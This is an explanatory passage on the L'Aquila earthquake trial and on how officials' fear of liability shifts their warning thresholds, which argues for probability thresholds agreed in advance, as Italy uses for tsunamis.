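For several months before April 2009, small earthquakes shook L'Aquila, a city in central Italy. On 31 March, six scientists and engineers met there with Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of Italy's civil protection department, to assess the danger. In a television interview shortly before the meeting, De Bernardinis said that the small earthquakes were a good sign because they were releasing energy, and agreed that people could relax with a glass of wine. Seismologists do not consider such a series reassuring. On 6 April an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 struck the city at night and killed 309 people.

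In October 2012 a court convicted all seven men of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The case was about reassurances given to residents before the earthquake, although many news reports said that the court had punished scientists for failing to predict it. Families in L'Aquila had traditionally gone outside after a strong tremor, but relatives testified that some of the victims had stayed indoors that night because of what the experts had said.

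An appeal court acquitted the six scientists and engineers in November 2014. It upheld De Bernardinis's conviction for some of the deaths but reduced his sentence to a suspended term of two years. Italy's highest court confirmed both decisions a year later.

Giving a probability could have improved the advice. A series of small earthquakes can make a large one more than a hundred times as likely in the short term, but the chance on any one day usually stays below 1 per cent. Under the cost-loss rule, a chance that small would rarely justify evacuating a city, though it might justify less disruptive advice, such as sleeping away from the weakest buildings. If the officials had said that a large earthquake was still unlikely but much more likely than usual, residents would have had no reason to give up their habit of going outside.

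### How fear of liability affects warnings

An official who might face trial has to consider the consequences for themselves as well as for the public. Suppose the public is best served by a warning whenever the chance of the event is at least 5 per cent. If the official expects a missed event to be 200 times as bad for their career as a false alarm, their personal threshold is 1/200, or 0.5 per cent, and they would warn on many days when the public would be better off without a warning. If a false alarm would bring more blame than a missed event, the official would instead withhold warnings that would benefit the public.

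Italian authorities may have over-warned the public three months after the L'Aquila convictions. In January 2013, after a series of tremors in Garfagnana, in Tuscany, they alerted local councils that a stronger earthquake was possible. Thousands of people spent the night outdoors, and no large earthquake came. The timing suggests that officials had the trial in mind, but they might have issued the warning anyway.

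Liability can also make fixed rules attractive, because a duty officer who departs from the decision matrix, even on good evidence, has to defend the choice alone if it turns out badly. It could increase automation bias too, since overruling a machine's recommendation leaves a record that an investigator can find later, while accepting the recommendation looks like normal procedure.

A probability threshold agreed in advance can offer the officer the same protection as the matrix. After the L'Aquila earthquake, the Italian government convened an international commission on earthquake forecasting, which in 2011 recommended clear procedures that link each protective action to a probability threshold. Italy now does this for tsunamis, so the duty officer does not have to decide alone how many false alarms are acceptable. The Major Risks Commission, which had met in L'Aquila in 2009, recommended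 the tsunami threshold.

A threshold would not protect scientists who calculated the probability carelessly or officials who misled the public, as the courts found De Bernardinis had done. It could also make negligence easier to prove. In the Valencia case, investigators have had to reconstruct when officials knew enough to send an alert. If an authority had promised to warn at 2 per cent, an official who saw a forecast of 10 per cent and waited would find the delay very hard to defend.
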